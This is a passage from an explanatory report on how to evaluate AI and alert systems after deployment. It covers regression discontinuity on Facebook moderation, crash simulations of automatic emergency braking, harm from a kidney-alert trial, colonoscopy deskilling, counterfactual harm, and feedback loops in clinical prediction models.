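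Usually the score is not the only thing that matters. Users may report a comment that scores below the threshold, and another rule may protect one above it. Evaluators then use a "fuzzy" version of the design:

effect of the intervention = jump in the outcome at the threshold ÷ jump in the share of cases that get the intervention.

Suppose a platform deletes 20% of comments just below the threshold and 80% just above it. Discussions contain an average of 0.50 later rule-breaking comments when the original comment was just below the threshold, and 0.44 when it was just above. Dividing the difference of −0.06 by the 0.60 difference in deletion rates gives an effect of −0.10, or one fewer rule-breaking comment for every ten deletions.

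In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) applied this design to 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scored comments for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold, so that readers saw them only if they chose to show all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a second, higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them. The researchers looked at comments within five percentage points of each threshold and gave more weight to the closest ones.

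Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, including by people other than the comment's author. In longer threads, the effect was not statistically significant. After Facebook deleted a comment, its author posted less for a while and then gradually returned to their usual rate, but continued to break the rules less often. Hiding comments had small effects that could have been due to chance.

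Comments just below the deletion threshold were mostly hidden, so the study's result for deletion compares it with hiding. The study has no direct comparison between deleting a comment and leaving it in full view. Deletion also came with a warning, and with a one-day suspension for authors who had already broken the rules recently, so some of the effect on authors may come from the warning or suspension.

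The outcome measure also omits rule-breaking that Facebook missed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured later rule-breaking by counting the comments that Facebook hid or deleted. If some commenters learned to word their threats in ways the software missed, they would appear to have reformed.

Later randomised trials support the result for hiding. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two such trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. In the second, software hid content with a high toxicity score from one group's newsfeed, while the other group saw everything. The first group saw less offensive content but did not behave differently. However, Nextdoor is a different platform, and offensive posts are not the same as incitement. The trials also did not test deletion with a warning.

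### Checking that only the intervention changes at the threshold

The main assumption of regression discontinuity is that, without the intervention, outcomes would change smoothly across the threshold. This assumption fails if people can manipulate the scores. Suppose a program accepts patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more, and a doctor worried about a patient at 9.8% repeats the blood pressure reading until it raises the risk to 10%. If doctors do this, the group just above the threshold will include more patients they were worried about.

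If there are unusually many cases just above the threshold and unusually few just below, someone has probably been adjusting scores. Evaluators can also compare what happened before the intervention, such as how often each author had broken the rules the month before. These measures should not jump at the threshold, since a deletion can't affect what happened before it. Evaluators can also repeat the analysis at a score where the system does nothing different. If an "effect" appears there too, the method is picking up something other than the intervention.

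Even when the assumption holds, the result applies only near the threshold. The Facebook study can't show what deleting the most blatant threats achieves, or what would happen if Facebook started deleting much milder comments. But it does measure the effect on borderline cases, which is what a platform needs to know when deciding whether to move its threshold slightly.

Using only borderline cases also takes a lot of data. A randomised trial in the invented hospital would need about 470,000 stays to detect the alert's effect on deaths. If only a fifth of flagged patients had scores close enough to the threshold, a regression discontinuity study would need around 1.2 million stays, even if the alert helped those patients as much as the others.

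Hospitals face a further problem because they update their models and thresholds. A patient with a 12% risk might get treatment when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. If the hospital bases each update on how earlier patients fared, one patient's treatment can affect whether the next patient is treated, which the standard method does not account for.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating the score each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold. Patients who arrived at different times can then be compared if their full sets of scores are similar.

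The method was tested on simulated patients, for whom the true effect was known. In one simulation, a clinic referred people at risk of heart disease to a prevention programme and kept changing the threshold so that about 30% were referred. With 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7. The method was less accurate when the model itself changed. In a simulation where the true effect on heart attacks and strokes was 9.0 points, it estimated 13.2, with a 95% range of 3.9 to 22.5.

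Across 2,000 repetitions of the simulation, the method had smaller errors than four alternatives. But the simulated clinics followed the threshold strictly, and nobody tried to get around it. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues recommend that hospitals update their models gradually and not too often, because frequent updates can respond to random noise and make the effect harder to estimate.

### Replaying a crash with different brakes

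A computer can simulate a recorded crash with AEB added, or a recorded AEB stop with AEB removed. Unlike the other designs, this estimates the missing outcome for each individual event. But the estimate depends on assumptions, and the most important is usually what the driver would have done.

Seacrist and colleagues used crashes from a large American study that had recorded people's everyday driving. Drivers in the chosen age groups had hit the vehicle ahead in 99 crashes, 40 of which had usable radar data. For each of these 40, the researchers estimated when AEB would have started to brake. They then applied the braking that a recent car of the same make and type had shown on a test track, reduced it for wet or snowy roads, and calculated whether the car would have stopped in time.

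AEB prevented 33 of the 40 crashes, or 83%, assuming it worked at any speed. When the researchers switched it off above 58 km/h, a common limit at the time, the figure fell to 73%.

The simulated drivers did not react to the warning that normally comes with AEB. The researchers call this a worst case, because a real driver might brake sooner after a warning. This assumption probably made little difference to the total, since AEB prevented the crash in all seven cases where the driver had done nothing.

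Another assumption made AEB look worse. Once the system started to brake, the simulation used its braking in place of the driver's. In one crash, a teenager had braked hard enough to slow the car to 23 km/h before it hit the one in front. With AEB, the simulated car hit at 52 km/h. A real car would probably have kept the driver's harder braking.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. In the seven crashes that AEB did not prevent, it cut impact speed by 41% on average, according to the study. But the study measured this reduction from the speed at which AEB started to brake, before most of the drivers had finished slowing down on their own. The real impact speeds, listed in the study's appendix, averaged 29 km/h. AEB lowered that average only to 26 km/h, and three of the seven impacts were harder than in real life.

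Assumptions about the driver matter even more when the evaluator removes AEB from a recorded stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 54 km/h (15 metres per second) and AEB begins to brake 18 metres from a stationary lorry. The car stops in time. Without AEB, the driver would have needed a distance of

v × t + v² ÷ (2a),

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the driver brakes and a is the deceleration. If the driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the results are:

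| Driver would have braked | Outcome without AEB |
|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds later | Stops 20 cm short of the lorry |
| 0.5 seconds later | Hits it at 27 km/h |
| 1 second later | Hits it at 48 km/h |
| Not at all | Hits it at 54 km/h |

A difference of a quarter of a second in the driver's braking delay can change whether this stop counts as a save. An evaluator who assumes an inattentive driver, as Betschinske and Peters did, will count many more such stops as saves than one who assumes an alert driver. It is better to run the simulation with a range of realistic delays and report how the number of saves changes. If the carmaker first ran the system silently, its logs would show how quickly real drivers braked in the situations where AEB would have braked for them.

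Evaluators can also check a simulation against crash records. The 83% from Seacrist and colleagues is far above the 49% that PARTS found in police reports. The simulation included many minor crashes that might never have reached the police, which would help explain the gap, since AEB prevented 14 of the 16 that the original study had classed as minor. Drivers in the PARTS data may also have switched AEB off. But the simulation covered only 40 crashes, because radar data were missing or unreliable for the other 59, so it is weak evidence about how many crashes AEB prevents on real roads. It is more useful for comparing designs, such as AEB with and without a speed limit.

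An evaluator who replays only crashes also can't measure AEB's downsides. Braking was needed in every sampled case, so the simulation contains no needless braking and no following cars that might hit the one that stopped. The evaluator would have to run the software on recordings of ordinary driving too to find those.

### Before and after

The simplest comparison is between outcomes before and after an organisation switches a system on. Organisations use it often because it needs no second group or threshold. It is also the least reliable, because anything else that changed over the same period may have affected the outcomes.

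A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things usually change over the same period. In the PARTS data, crashes dipped in 2020 because of the pandemic lockdowns, so a carmaker that introduced AEB at the start of that year could have seen crashes fall even if the system never worked. A before-and-after comparison during the pandemic could also have hidden a real benefit of the sepsis alerts in SCREEN.

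A less obvious problem arises when organisations intervene because things have just gone badly. A user might break a platform's rules twice a month on average, but with a lot of variation. The platform steps in after a month with four violations. The next month the user is back to two, and the intervention appears to have halved the rule-breaking. Statisticians call this return to the average "regression to the mean". It also affects hospitals that buy an alert system after an unusually deadly winter.

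Very large samples don't remove regression to the mean. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) follows 9.3 million Reddit users before and after 11.8 million moderation events. Chance hardly matters at that scale, but moderators act just after someone has broken a rule, and many of those users would have behaved better afterwards anyway. The study's main comparisons are more reliable because they are between users moderated for different reasons or in different ways. Regression to the mean affects all of these users, though it may affect some groups more than others. The Facebook study handles this better because authors just below the threshold had also just posted something close to incitement.

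The usual improvement is to add a group that did not get the system:

effect = change in the group with the system − change in the group without it.

Suppose the death rate among high-risk patients falls from 6.0% to 5.4% after a hospital installs an alert, and from 6.1% to 5.6% over the same period at a similar hospital without one. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives an estimated effect of 0.1 percentage points, instead of 0.6. This assumes that the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Evaluators can test that by checking whether the rates moved together in the years before the alert, though a new sepsis team at one hospital could still bias the comparison.

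A before-and-after comparison is much more convincing when the evaluator controls the conditions. AAA could repeat its 2019 pedestrian test six years later with the same speed, lighting and dummy, so when the newer cars did much better, the cars were the obvious explanation. Evaluators can't keep conditions constant like this in hospitals or on public roads.

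## Harm caused by interventions, and how to weigh it against the saves

The net gain of 6 lives in the hypothetical hospital doesn't show that 4 patients died because of the alert. To prevent such deaths, the hospital would have to know how the alert caused them. An intervention can lead to unnecessary treatment or distract staff from something more urgent. It can also change how people work, so that they do worse when the AI is off.

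### Acting on something harmless

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps, some of which could become cancer. AI software that marks possible polyps on the screen helps doctors find more of them, but it also leads doctors to remove more harmless ones. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* puts the increase in removals of non-precancerous polyps at roughly 11% to 39%. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* points out that such a removal can mean an unnecessary procedure, laboratory costs and anxiety for the patient, with no cancer prevented.

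The benefit is harder to measure. Patients of doctors who find more precancerous polyps are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so the software may well prevent some cancers. But no randomised trial has yet shown that it reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, and many of the extra precancerous polyps it finds are tiny.

A wrongful removal on a social media platform takes away a post's audience and may discourage its author from posting again. Users in the Facebook study temporarily posted less after a deletion. Some of the deleted comments were probably harmless, since all of them were borderline, but the study did not separate those from the rest. A platform might want someone who posts threats to post less, but not someone who made a joke.

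A platform could separate the two by asking reviewers to judge a random sample of comments from just above and just below the threshold, without knowing which ones the software had deleted. Among people whose comments were judged harmless, it could then compare how much they posted afterwards when the software deleted the comment and when it didn't. The comments people never write could easily outnumber those wrongly removed. If a platform wrongly removes 50,000 comments by different people, and each of them then writes two fewer, it loses another 100,000.

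### Looking in the wrong place

Needless alerts also take nurses away from other patients, a harm that trials randomising individual patients can miss.

An AI can also misdirect attention by rating a sick patient as safe. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed 10 old intensive care cases, with and without AI predictions, and rated how concerned they were about each patient. When the predictions were most accurate, participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases than they were without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they were 96% to 120% worse, where 100% worse means being unable to tell the two apart at all.

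Participants did well without AI on some of the cases the software got wrong, so the predictions led them into errors they would not otherwise have made. They were reading old records, though, and a nurse at the bedside might notice that a patient rated "low risk" looked ill. The experiment also doesn't show how often a real system is this misleading. If good predictions improved nurses' judgement by 60% and bad ones worsened it by 108%, the average would still improve as long as fewer than about 36% of predictions were bad, even if the bad ones led to deaths.

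### More deaths at two hospitals

The strongest evidence that an alert can kill patients comes from a trial reported in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). The trial tested a pop-up warning that a patient's kidney function had suddenly dropped. The software applied a fixed rule to blood test results, with no machine learning, but it interrupted doctors as an AI alert would.

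The trial randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half of them, the warning appeared when someone who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It offered a link to low-risk tests but didn't recommend any particular treatment. For the others, the software logged the warning silently. The software generated 226,316 warnings, including the silent ones, or about 38 per patient.

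The main outcome was death, dialysis or worsening kidney injury within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deaths alone were just as evenly matched overall, but not at each type of hospital (the figures for the teaching hospitals are calculated by subtraction):

| Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with alert | Deaths without alert | Relative risk of death (95% range) |
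|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 6,030 | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | About 1 |

At the two non-teaching hospitals, about 27 more patients with the alert died than expected from the death rate without it. At the teaching hospitals, about 28 fewer died. An independent board checked the results four times during the trial but did not look at each hospital separately.

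Chance could explain the extra deaths, despite their p-value of 0.003, because the researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing that results differed between them. A test for any difference in the alert's effect on deaths across the six hospitals gave a p-value of 0.05, which is much weaker evidence. However, the death rate at the non-teaching hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, so the rate in the group without alerts was not unusually low.

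The patients with alerts may also have been sicker to begin with. Adjusting for age, test results and other differences reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58, with a 95% range of 1.08 to 2.31. These differences may explain some of the extra deaths, but probably not all.

If the alert did cause deaths, nobody knows how. Across all six hospitals, doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with the alert and 34.8% of those without it. Too much fluid can be dangerous, but Wilson and colleagues found no sign that fluids explained the deaths. The number of other alerts and the type of clinician who saw the warning did not appear to explain them either. The researchers suggest that the alerts may have distracted doctors from more important care, or pressured them to act when nothing was needed. Larger hospitals may also have had better safeguards, such as checks on drug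 doses. The trial could not test these ideas directly.

The evidence from other trials is mixed. An earlier trial by the same group, at a different medical centre, had death rates of 7.7% with alerts and 7.1% without, a difference that could easily be chance. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a review that pooled the research, found that such alerts probably do not reduce deaths by as much as 10%. The alerts may slow the worsening of kidney injury, but they were linked to more dialysis.

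The harm at the two hospitals is plausible but unproven. Even so, the trial found no clear benefit that a hospital could weigh against the risk of installing this kind of alert. Weaker studies might have given the hospital false confidence. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that 7 of 10 non-randomised studies had found better patient outcomes, while the three randomised trials were less favourable.

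Ethics boards had waived consent for the trial partly because they thought the alert was unlikely to affect patients' welfare. Wilson and colleagues later wrote that the assumption of minimal risk was wrong.

### Doctors who have got used to help

An AI that does no harm while it is running may still leave people less able to manage without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

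The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Near the end of 2021, the centres began using AI on randomly chosen days. The study compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before this change with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

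The study's explanation is that doctors who get used to the software become less focused when it is off. An earlier experiment gives this some support, because doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them. In a published reply to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that doctors may be waiting for the software's markers when they should be searching for polyps.

But this was a before-and-after comparison, and Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, on January 1, 2022. That allowed the centres to take many more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons not in the records. Detection at the two centres with the largest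 falls had been unusually high beforehand, so regression to the mean may also explain some of the decline.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than before the software arrived. Perhaps the doctors had become worse and the software only partly made up for it. Perhaps patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, whether or not the AI was on. The study's results are consistent with either explanation.

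If the doctors did lose skill, ordinary trials of the software could be misleading. A trial that covered only the second period would show AI finding adenomas in an extra 2.9% of patients (25.3% versus 22.4%). Yet the doctors had found adenomas in a larger share of patients before they had any AI. Dependence on the software therefore makes a trial overestimate the benefit, which is the opposite of what contamination does.

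The effect on patients is uncertain too. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Doctors found cancer in six patients before the change and eight afterwards.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Here are the results of both studies. The Norwegian figures are the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the levels in the two countries aren't directly comparable.

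| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after getting used to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group got significantly worse after the AI was removed. But for the experienced doctors, the 95% range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software.

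*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is closer to the Polish study in this respect, because the Japanese centre it covers had AI in only half of its examination rooms. It found no decline in detection during examinations done without AI between 2021 and 2023. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The evidence that AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy is weak, but it justifies checking for this effect.

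van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another reply to the Polish study, argue that doctors may just be moving their effort to other tasks, such as making sure that they examine the whole bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills that doctors need when the software fails. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. This would cost little, and it would give hospitals the comparison they need to detect a loss of skill.

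### How many deaths an average can hide

The kidney trial shows that an average can hide harm to a whole group of patients. An average can also hide harm to some patients within a group, and then even a perfect trial may not reveal it.

Let p₀ be the risk of death without the system and p₁ the risk with it. Everyone the system kills dies when it is running, so the share killed can't be greater than p₁. All of them would have lived without it, so the share can't be greater than 1 − p₀ either. And if deaths go up overall, the system must have killed at least enough people to account for the rise. Therefore

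max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share killed ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

In the invented hospital, p₀ is 1.00% and p₁ is 0.94%. The alert therefore killed between 0% and 0.94% of the 10,000 patients, or between 0 and 94 people. The true number is 4. At the upper limit, the alert would have saved 100 patients and killed 94.

More patients would not narrow this range, but more information about each patient can. *What's the Harm?* proves that the narrowest possible range comes from calculating the limits separately for each kind of patient and then adding them up. Suppose the hospital can divide its patients into three groups:

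| Invented example | Patients | Deaths without alert | Deaths with alert | Fewest killed | Most killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already close to death | 50 | 48 | 46 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak kidneys | 1,000 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 13 |
| Everyone else | 8,950 | 42 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 94 | 3 | 50 |

The range is now 3 to 50 instead of 0 to 94. The lower limit rises because deaths increased among patients with weak kidneys. The upper limit falls mainly because 48 of the 50 patients in the first group would have died anyway, so the alert could have killed at most two of them.

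In real data, chance also affects the death rates, which makes the range less certain. If the rates at the two non-teaching hospitals in the kidney trial were exactly right, the alert killed at least 7% of the patients there who received it. The overall rates, 8.9% in both arms of the trial, are compatible with the alert having caused no deaths. But with enough ways of dividing patients, some group will appear by chance to have been harmed. Evaluators should therefore choose the groups in advance, or test them again in a new trial.

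*What's the Harm?* also shows that a trial can determine the exact share of patients harmed only if, for each kind of patient, the outcome is certain either with the intervention or without it.

### Does a death caused count for more than a death prevented?

If the alert saves 10 patients and kills 4, someone still has to decide whether a death it causes should count the same as a life it saves. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates the question with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%.

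Two treatments each leave 80 of every 100 patients alive. The first saves 30 who would have died and kills nobody, while the second saves 40 but kills 10 who would have recovered without it. According to the paper, doctors systematically favour the first treatment, although a trial that counted only survivors would find the two equally good.

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as how much better off a person would have been under a default action, such as no treatment. If the person would have been no better off, the harm is zero. Benefit is the same comparison in the other direction. The net effect is then the average benefit minus the average harm, and a decision-maker who especially wants to avoid causing harm can give harm extra weight:

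value = benefit − (1 + λ) × harm.

If λ is 0, harm and benefit count equally. The invented alert's value is 10 − (1 + λ) × 4, which is positive as long as causing a death counts as less than 2.5 times as bad as failing to prevent one.

A real hospital would know only that the net gain was 6, not that the alert killed 4 people, so the value would be 6 − λ × the number killed. Suppose the hospital sets λ at 0.5. If the alert killed 3 people, it is worth the equivalent of 4.5 lives. If it killed 50, its value is −19, and it does more harm than good. So even after running a perfect trial and agreeing on λ, the hospital might still not know whether to use the alert.

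The answer also depends on the default. If the default is no alert, introducing the alert harms the 4 patients it kills. But if the alert has been running for years and the hospital treats that as the default, switching it off would harm the 10 patients it would have saved.

One objection is that only the averages should guide policy, because nobody knows before the alert sounds which patients it would save and which it would kill. As far as anyone can tell, each patient has a 1.00% risk of death without the alert and a 0.94% risk with it, and would probably prefer the lower risk. If the hospital refuses the alert to avoid causing 4 deaths, 10 other patients will die, and their deaths are just as bad for them and their families.

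This is a strong argument when nobody can tell the patients apart. But the overall average is a poor guide if the hospital knows that the alert raises the risk for some of them. In the table above, the hospital could switch off the alert for patients with weak kidneys, which would reduce total deaths from 94 to 91. It doesn't need to give harm special weight to justify that, because it is using the average for each group. The disagreement about λ matters mainly for the harm that remains afterward.

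Such groups are hard to find. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes the earlier kidney-alert trial, where a reanalysis suggested that the alerts might most help older patients, women and those with better initial blood test results. A hospital would want a new trial to confirm this before relying on it.

### The price of a needless alert

So far, we have weighed only deaths. Most needless alerts kill nobody, but they still take time and lead to unnecessary tests. One simple measure is the number of alerts per life saved. The invented hospital issues 1,000 alerts and saves 10 patients, which is 100 alerts per life. Subtracting the 4 patients killed leaves a net gain of 6 lives, or about 167 alerts for each.

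Whether 167 alerts per life gained is too many depends on how much time each alert takes and what harm it does. If each takes a nurse 10 minutes, the hospital spends about 28 hours of nursing time per life gained, which is a good use of time by the standards of most medical care. But suppose that some needless alerts also delay care for other patients. With 820 needless alerts and a net gain of 6 lives, the benefit disappears if one in 137 of those alerts leads to another patient's death.

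Statisticians often compare alert systems before anyone has measured deaths. Decision-curve analysis puts correct and needless alerts on the same scale:

net benefit = TP ÷ N − (FP ÷ N) × pₜ ÷ (1 − pₜ),

where TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of needless ones and N the number of cases. The threshold pₜ is the lowest risk at which someone would want an alert. Someone who would accept nine needless alerts to get one correct one has a threshold of 1 in 10, or 10%, and each needless alert then cancels one-ninth of a correct one.

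For the invented hospital, a threshold of 10% gives

180 ÷ 10,000 − (820 ÷ 10,000) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.0089.

This is as good as 89 correct alerts per 10,000 stays with no needless ones. But staff were already treating 130 of the 180 patients, so only 50 of the correct alerts led to earlier treatment. The last column below counts those 50 as correct and the other 950 alerts as needless.

| Lowest risk that justifies an alert | Needless alerts accepted per correct one | Net benefit per 10,000 stays, counting 180 correct alerts | Net benefit, counting only 50 |
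|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 163 | 31 |
| 5% | 19 | 137 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 89 | −56 |
| 25% | 3 | −93 | −267 |

At a threshold of 10%, the alert looks clearly worthwhile if all 180 correct alerts count, but worse than having no alert if only the useful 50 do. The last column slightly understates the alert's value, since an alert about a patient who is already being treated wastes time but probably won't lead to unnecessary drugs. Even so, a hospital should find out how many of its alerts give staff new information before using this formula.

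The table also shows why reasonable people can disagree about the same system. A patient who fears sepsis might accept 49 needless checks to catch one case, while the nurse who has to do them might accept only nine. If 50 alerts are useful, the patient would want the system and the nurse would not. Each needless alert takes up the nurse's time, and the nurse may know of other patients who need that time more.

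An intervention's mistakes often harm people other than those it helps. If automatic emergency braking stops a car for no reason, its driver might be annoyed, but the driver behind might crash. A platform that removes a harmless joke avoids the risk of leaving up a threat, but the joke's author loses the audience. If using AI does make doctors worse at colonoscopy without it, the harm falls on patients whose appointments are on a day when the software is down. An organisation that sets the threshold for intervening by asking only its own staff, or only the people who bought the system, will probably give too little weight to harm to everyone else.

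## Measuring an AI whose interventions change the outcomes it predicts

A hospital that keeps its alert still has to check that the alert continues to work. If staff act on the alerts and prevent some of the harm, precision and sensitivity will both get worse when the hospital recalculates them from each year's records.

In the invented hospital, 180 of the 1,000 alerts were correct, and 50 of those 180 patients got treatment sooner because of the alert. Suppose the earlier treatment stops 40 of the 50 from deteriorating. The records then contain 40 patients who had an alert and stayed well, and their alerts look exactly like false alarms.

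| Invented example | Without any response to the alerts | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, then deterioration | 180 | 140 |
| Alert, no deterioration | 820 | 860 |
| Missed cases | 120 | 120 |
| Precision | 18% | 14% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 54% |

(The table ignores the 4 patients killed by needless treatment. If the hospital recorded their deaths as deterioration, they would look like correct alerts, so the harm would make the system seem more accurate.)

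The size of the drop depends on how often staff respond and how well the treatment works:

apparent precision = true precision × (1 − f × e),

where f is the share of correctly flagged patients who get treatment because of the alert, and e is the share of those patients in whom it prevents the harm. Here f is 50 out of 180, or 28%, and e is 80%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* varies the same two quantities to see how they change the measured performance of a published model. If staff ignored every alert, precision would stay at 18%, so a hospital where the alert is useless could report better figures than one where it works.

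*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose interventions change the outcomes it predicts as a victim of its own success. The paper suggests measuring how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If they follow them often and the model's accuracy falls, the model may be helping. This is only a hint, because accuracy would also fall if the model no longer suited the hospital's patients.

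This effect can't explain every bad result. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, suggest that it may shed new light on results like the low scores of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. But that model caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. It seems very unlikely that its true sensitivity was 60%, because the alerts would then have had to prevent about 1,700 further cases, or two-thirds of all the patients it correctly flagged.

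Many organisations may not be checking how their AI tools perform after launch. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US medical device regulator, had a plan for doing so. They propose formal tests of whether performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance. If the invented hospital ran such a test on its raw records with a tolerance of two percentage points, it would eventually conclude that a working alert had failed.

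### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

The opposite error is more dangerous, because the AI appears to perform better while patients do worse. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to survive longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

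With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| Patients | Alive at 6 months, everyone treated | Alive at 6 months, only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival rates in the two groups now differ more.

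van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUROC means harm. They assume that the model divides patients into two groups and that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. The model then changes treatment for only one group, which makes the change in AUROC easy to interpret:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
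| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A sepsis alert is closest to the last row, so a fall in AUROC might be good news. But real hospitals rarely start from treating everyone or no one, and their patients change over time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model that was never properly tested did harm. For new models, they recommend a trial that randomises which caregivers have access to the model.

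They also proved that, in this simple setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after launch can't have changed anyone's outcome. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. If doctors act on that prediction and reduce the risk to 10%, the model is no longer calibrated. A model that stays calibrated either left treatment as it was or changed it only where that made no difference. In a real hospital, a model could also stay calibrated if it helped some patients and harmed others with the same score, so that the effects cancelled out.

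When a prediction is self-fulfilling, it can be impossible to tell afterward whether it was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a man in a coma after a cardiac arrest, whose doctors expect him to recover badly if at all. They and his family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well be reasonable, but his death means nobody can find out whether he would have recovered better than the doctors expected.

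### Retraining on the altered records

These errors can grow when a hospital retrains its model on records the model has already influenced. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model built on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. After several years of such deaths, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. Even if ECMO has improved, the hospital will have no records of transplant patients who benefited from it.

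Retraining can also break a model that works. Suppose that 100 patients a year show a pattern of test results, and that 50 of them would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags all 100, staff treat them, and only 10 deteriorate. A model retrained on that year's records would estimate these patients' risk at 10%. If that is below the alert threshold, the alerts stop and 50 patients deteriorate the following year.

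*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would weaken the feedback, but the model would learn mostly from patients it never flagged or whose doctors ignored it, who may be unusual. Another option is to train a model to predict what will happen under a specified treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues say this ideally uses data from randomised trials. It works with ordinary records only if they include every important factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

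### Strict and lenient decision-makers

The ECMO patients are an example of selective labels, a problem that Lakkaraju and colleagues named in 2017. With bail, a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether they would commit new crimes.

Judges presumably release the defendants who seem safest, based partly on information that no database contains, such as how a defendant behaves in court. A model that predicts well for the people released may do badly for the ones in jail.

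One remedy relies on judges being different. If a court assigns cases at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases some people whom the strict one would have detained. Suppose each judge gets 1,000 defendants:

| Invented example | Released | Released and reoffended | Detained, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 | 100 |
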